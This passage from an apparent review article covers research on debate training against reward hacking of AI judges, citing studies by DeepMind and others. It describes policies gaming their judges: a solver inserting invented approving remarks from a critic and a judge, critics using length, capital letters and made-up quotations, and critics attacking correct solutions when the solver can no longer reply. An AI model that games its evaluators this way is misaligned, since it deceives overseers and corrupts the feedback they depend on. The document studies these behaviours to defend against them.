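These policies were small, and the researchers had planted the tricks in their earlier training data. Without the planted tricks, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The study is therefore better evidence about which loophole a policy will find than about how often policies find one.

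A critic that points out the trick should lower f, and therefore the reward. But the same judge also determines the critic's reward, so the critic can learn tricks too.

### Early evidence from story questions

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama 3 8B to argue for assigned answers to questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Training the debaters to win made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, but there was no such gain from training consultants to persuade the judge.

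After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the stories, while the consultants became repetitive. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with a different one (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned the quirks of one judge. Rebuttal seemed to matter little, since the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. Because the debaters had to defend assigned answers, the study couldn't show whether training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

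### DeepMind's training study

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled those in the AIME, an American high school math competition. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

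Each debate works as follows:

1. The policy acts as the *solver*. It reasons in private, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, acts as the *critic*. It reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets 1 − r. If six votes out of eight favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
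5. The program updates the shared weights using examples of both roles.

To work out which turn deserves credit, the program picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it from the same starting point, and continues the debate from each version until there is a verdict. It then updates the weights using only that turn.

The researchers compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, which has no critic, and with training that directly rewards correct final answers. The last serves as an approximate ceiling. In debate and RLAIF, they used the true answers only for measurement.

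They tracked the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). With TP and FP for the right and wrong solutions it accepts, and TN and FN for the wrong and right solutions it rejects,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. In an invented example, 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.53. If the policy learns to be more convincing without getting more answers right, the judge might accept 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones. The average reward then rises from 0.75 to 0.96, while the MCC falls to 0.20.

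Something like this happened under ordinary RLAIF. The reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the policy's accuracy peaked early and then declined. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. Peak validation accuracy was 0.7474 with debate, 0.7263 without it and 0.7730 with true answers as the reward. Debate therefore recovered

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

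of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the truth.

That percentage is uncertain, partly because the ceiling comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point higher, the percentage would have been 37%, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. The debate figure pools four runs with different word limits and prompts, and the baseline pools three. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but concede that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

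Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain, and I agree. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer than one the developer has to stop at the right moment.

However, some of the stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A baseline at the lower rate would show how much this matters.

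### What the solver and the critic learned

One puzzle the baseline failed was about a secretary. During the day, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile one at a time, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon?

The policy reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, so the total is 704. The real judge accepted the policy's solution, which also included invented remarks by a critic who "can't find flaws" and a judge who finds the logic clear.

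About 90% of the baseline's solutions contained such impersonation by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training.

Tricks like this transfer easily from one problem to another. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the gap between training and validation rewards widened a lot when rewards were based on true answers, but only a little when they came from the judge. The researchers think this is because a judge's errors are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

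The debate solver didn't develop the same hacks, though it still took shortcuts. In one debate, it had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers. It reduced the problem to a cubic equation that needs three positive roots, but then used a boundary value at which the equation has only one real root, and got about 15.86 instead of the true minimum of about 15.97. The critic identified this error, and the judge ruled against the solution. For a correct solution to a different problem, the critic invented an objection about a special case, which the judge rejected after checking the algebra.

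The critic's default prompt included instructions to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely did by late training, because it got no reward for confirming them. Instructions to give the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour.

Rewards also overrode the solver's instructions. When its prompt told it to give convincing wrong answers, training still brought it to about the same peak accuracy as usual, with or without a critic. This is a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct.

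### Why the critiques needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. A likely reason is that when every solution loses, right and wrong ones earn the same reward, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

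The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit the private reasoning. Training was stable at all three limits, though at 150 words the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that dishonest critiques are acceptable in principle because a developer would deploy only the solver's first answer. The critic can therefore argue one side regardless of the facts, like a lawyer. The two researchers were less comfortable with what the critic wrote, which included words in all capitals and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw. A word limit controls such tactics but may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect that, with current models and rules, debate training will lead to judge hacking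 unless developers restrict the players.

### A weaker judge and an extra turn

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The judge could no longer solve many of the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debate. They compared giving the judge the solution alone, the solution with a critique, and a longer debate in which the solver also replied to the critique.

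The judge's MCC held up best in the longest debate and worst with the solution alone, and the policy's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and the extra reply produced a policy nearly as accurate as training with the standard judge and a critique alone. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, the reply had not helped. Because adding a turn to the debate helped with the weakened judge, the slower learning rate is less likely to explain all of debate's benefit.

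In the transcripts, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver replied with accusations and capital letters. The extra turn improved the first answer even though neither side argued well.

### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

*RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a more troubling result from a similar game. The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or the Qwen model itself. With the Llama judge, debate training raised the solver's accuracy more than training without a critic did, but less than training on true answers did.

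Yet in the longer version of the game, the judge rejected more and more *correct* solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, for example by calling a correct one incomplete. It had also learned to agree with the solver in its first turn and attack in its last, when the solver could no longer reply. The same happened more slowly with the Qwen judge.

Accuracy can still rise under such a judge because the solver learns from differences in reward. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones (invented figures), it rejects most right solutions, but they receive four times as much reward on average as wrong ones. Training stops working only when that difference disappears.

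The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Competition problems with room to improve | Harder questions from MATH, many already within the policy's reach |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Length of critique | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens |
| Last speaker | Critic, or solver in the longer version | Critic |
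| Runs | Three without a critic, four with one | One per method |

Wells and colleagues blame the design of their game, in which the critic always gains by attacking and has the last word. But DeepMind's main version also has both features, so they can't explain the difference alone. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' policy could already solve and judge most of its problems. They think this is why the team weakened it by capping its reasoning at 768 tokens. If a policy has little mathematics left to learn, persuasion may be the easiest way to gain more reward.

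I think the word limit is the most likely explanation, because DeepMind's critics also exploited the judge when they could write as much as they liked. DeepMind's standard judge also worked through the mathematics step by step before voting, which probably made it harder to sway. If this is right, the two studies largely agree that a critic without a word limit will learn to exploit the judge.

Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. But more elaborate rules may not be enough. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to test the prover–estimator game from the previous section. They designed the rewards to match the game's theoretical assumptions, but those assumptions still broke down.

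### Whether the critic has to learn

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a single critique from an untrained model provided most of the benefit of debate, which raises the question of whether training the critic is worthwhile. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* by simulating training without changing any weights. They sampled 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoured the solutions the judge rated highest and, separately, the critiques that most lowered the judge's rating of a solution.

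Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate on programming and formal proof tasks. Adding an ordinary critique reduced this loss of accuracy, but selecting stronger critiques made almost no further difference. By contrast, in DeepMind's preliminary runs, debates with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic.

Differences in method may explain the conflict. Selecting among 50 samples can't produce a trick that the model would almost never try, or carry a trick from one question to the next. Training can do both, and the policy may eventually learn to beat a critic that never changes. Gould and colleagues also used only 28 questions in their main tests, and their estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from better critiques.

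The judge may limit what a trained critic can achieve. In another DeepMind experiment, the critic trained with the answer key against a fixed solver. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong when its reward depended on its own verdict, but it progressed slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts were either too hard to change or too erratic for the critic to learn how to explain why a solution was right or wrong.

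### What mathematics can and cannot show

Mathematics suits these experiments because researchers can hide the correct answers during training and still use them to measure the results. They can see when the judge's verdicts are wrong and how much worse a method performs than training on the correct answers. With essays or research proposals, a rising reward could mean that the work is improving or that the model is fooling the judge more often, and researchers would have no answer key to check which is happening.

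But a judge of mathematics can check a critic's claims by calculation, and DeepMind's judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems unaided. Research proposals can't be checked this way, so a judge may find it harder to tell a persuasive bad argument from a good one. Carro and colleagues' finding that debate barely helped most model judges, even on factual claims, is another reason for caution. DeepMind's policy and judge also came from the same model family, so they may have the same blind spots, which would not be true of a person supervising a very different system.

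In one respect, the mathematics test may be too hard on debate. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flawed argument can still reach a right answer. After the critic exposed a flaw, the judge might therefore have had to solve the whole problem itself. On tasks where the reasoning is what matters, finding the flaw could be enough. (The accuracy figures have the same blind spot, since they count a right answer from bad reasoning as a success.)

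For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress with a stronger judge not used in training. This would probably catch tricks that work only on the training judge, but not those that work on judges in general. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained against reasoning judges got high scores by producing adversarial outputs, which also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark. Even strong judges such as GPT-4.1 were vulnerable. A second judge's approval is therefore weak evidence of progress unless people also audit a sample of the outputs.
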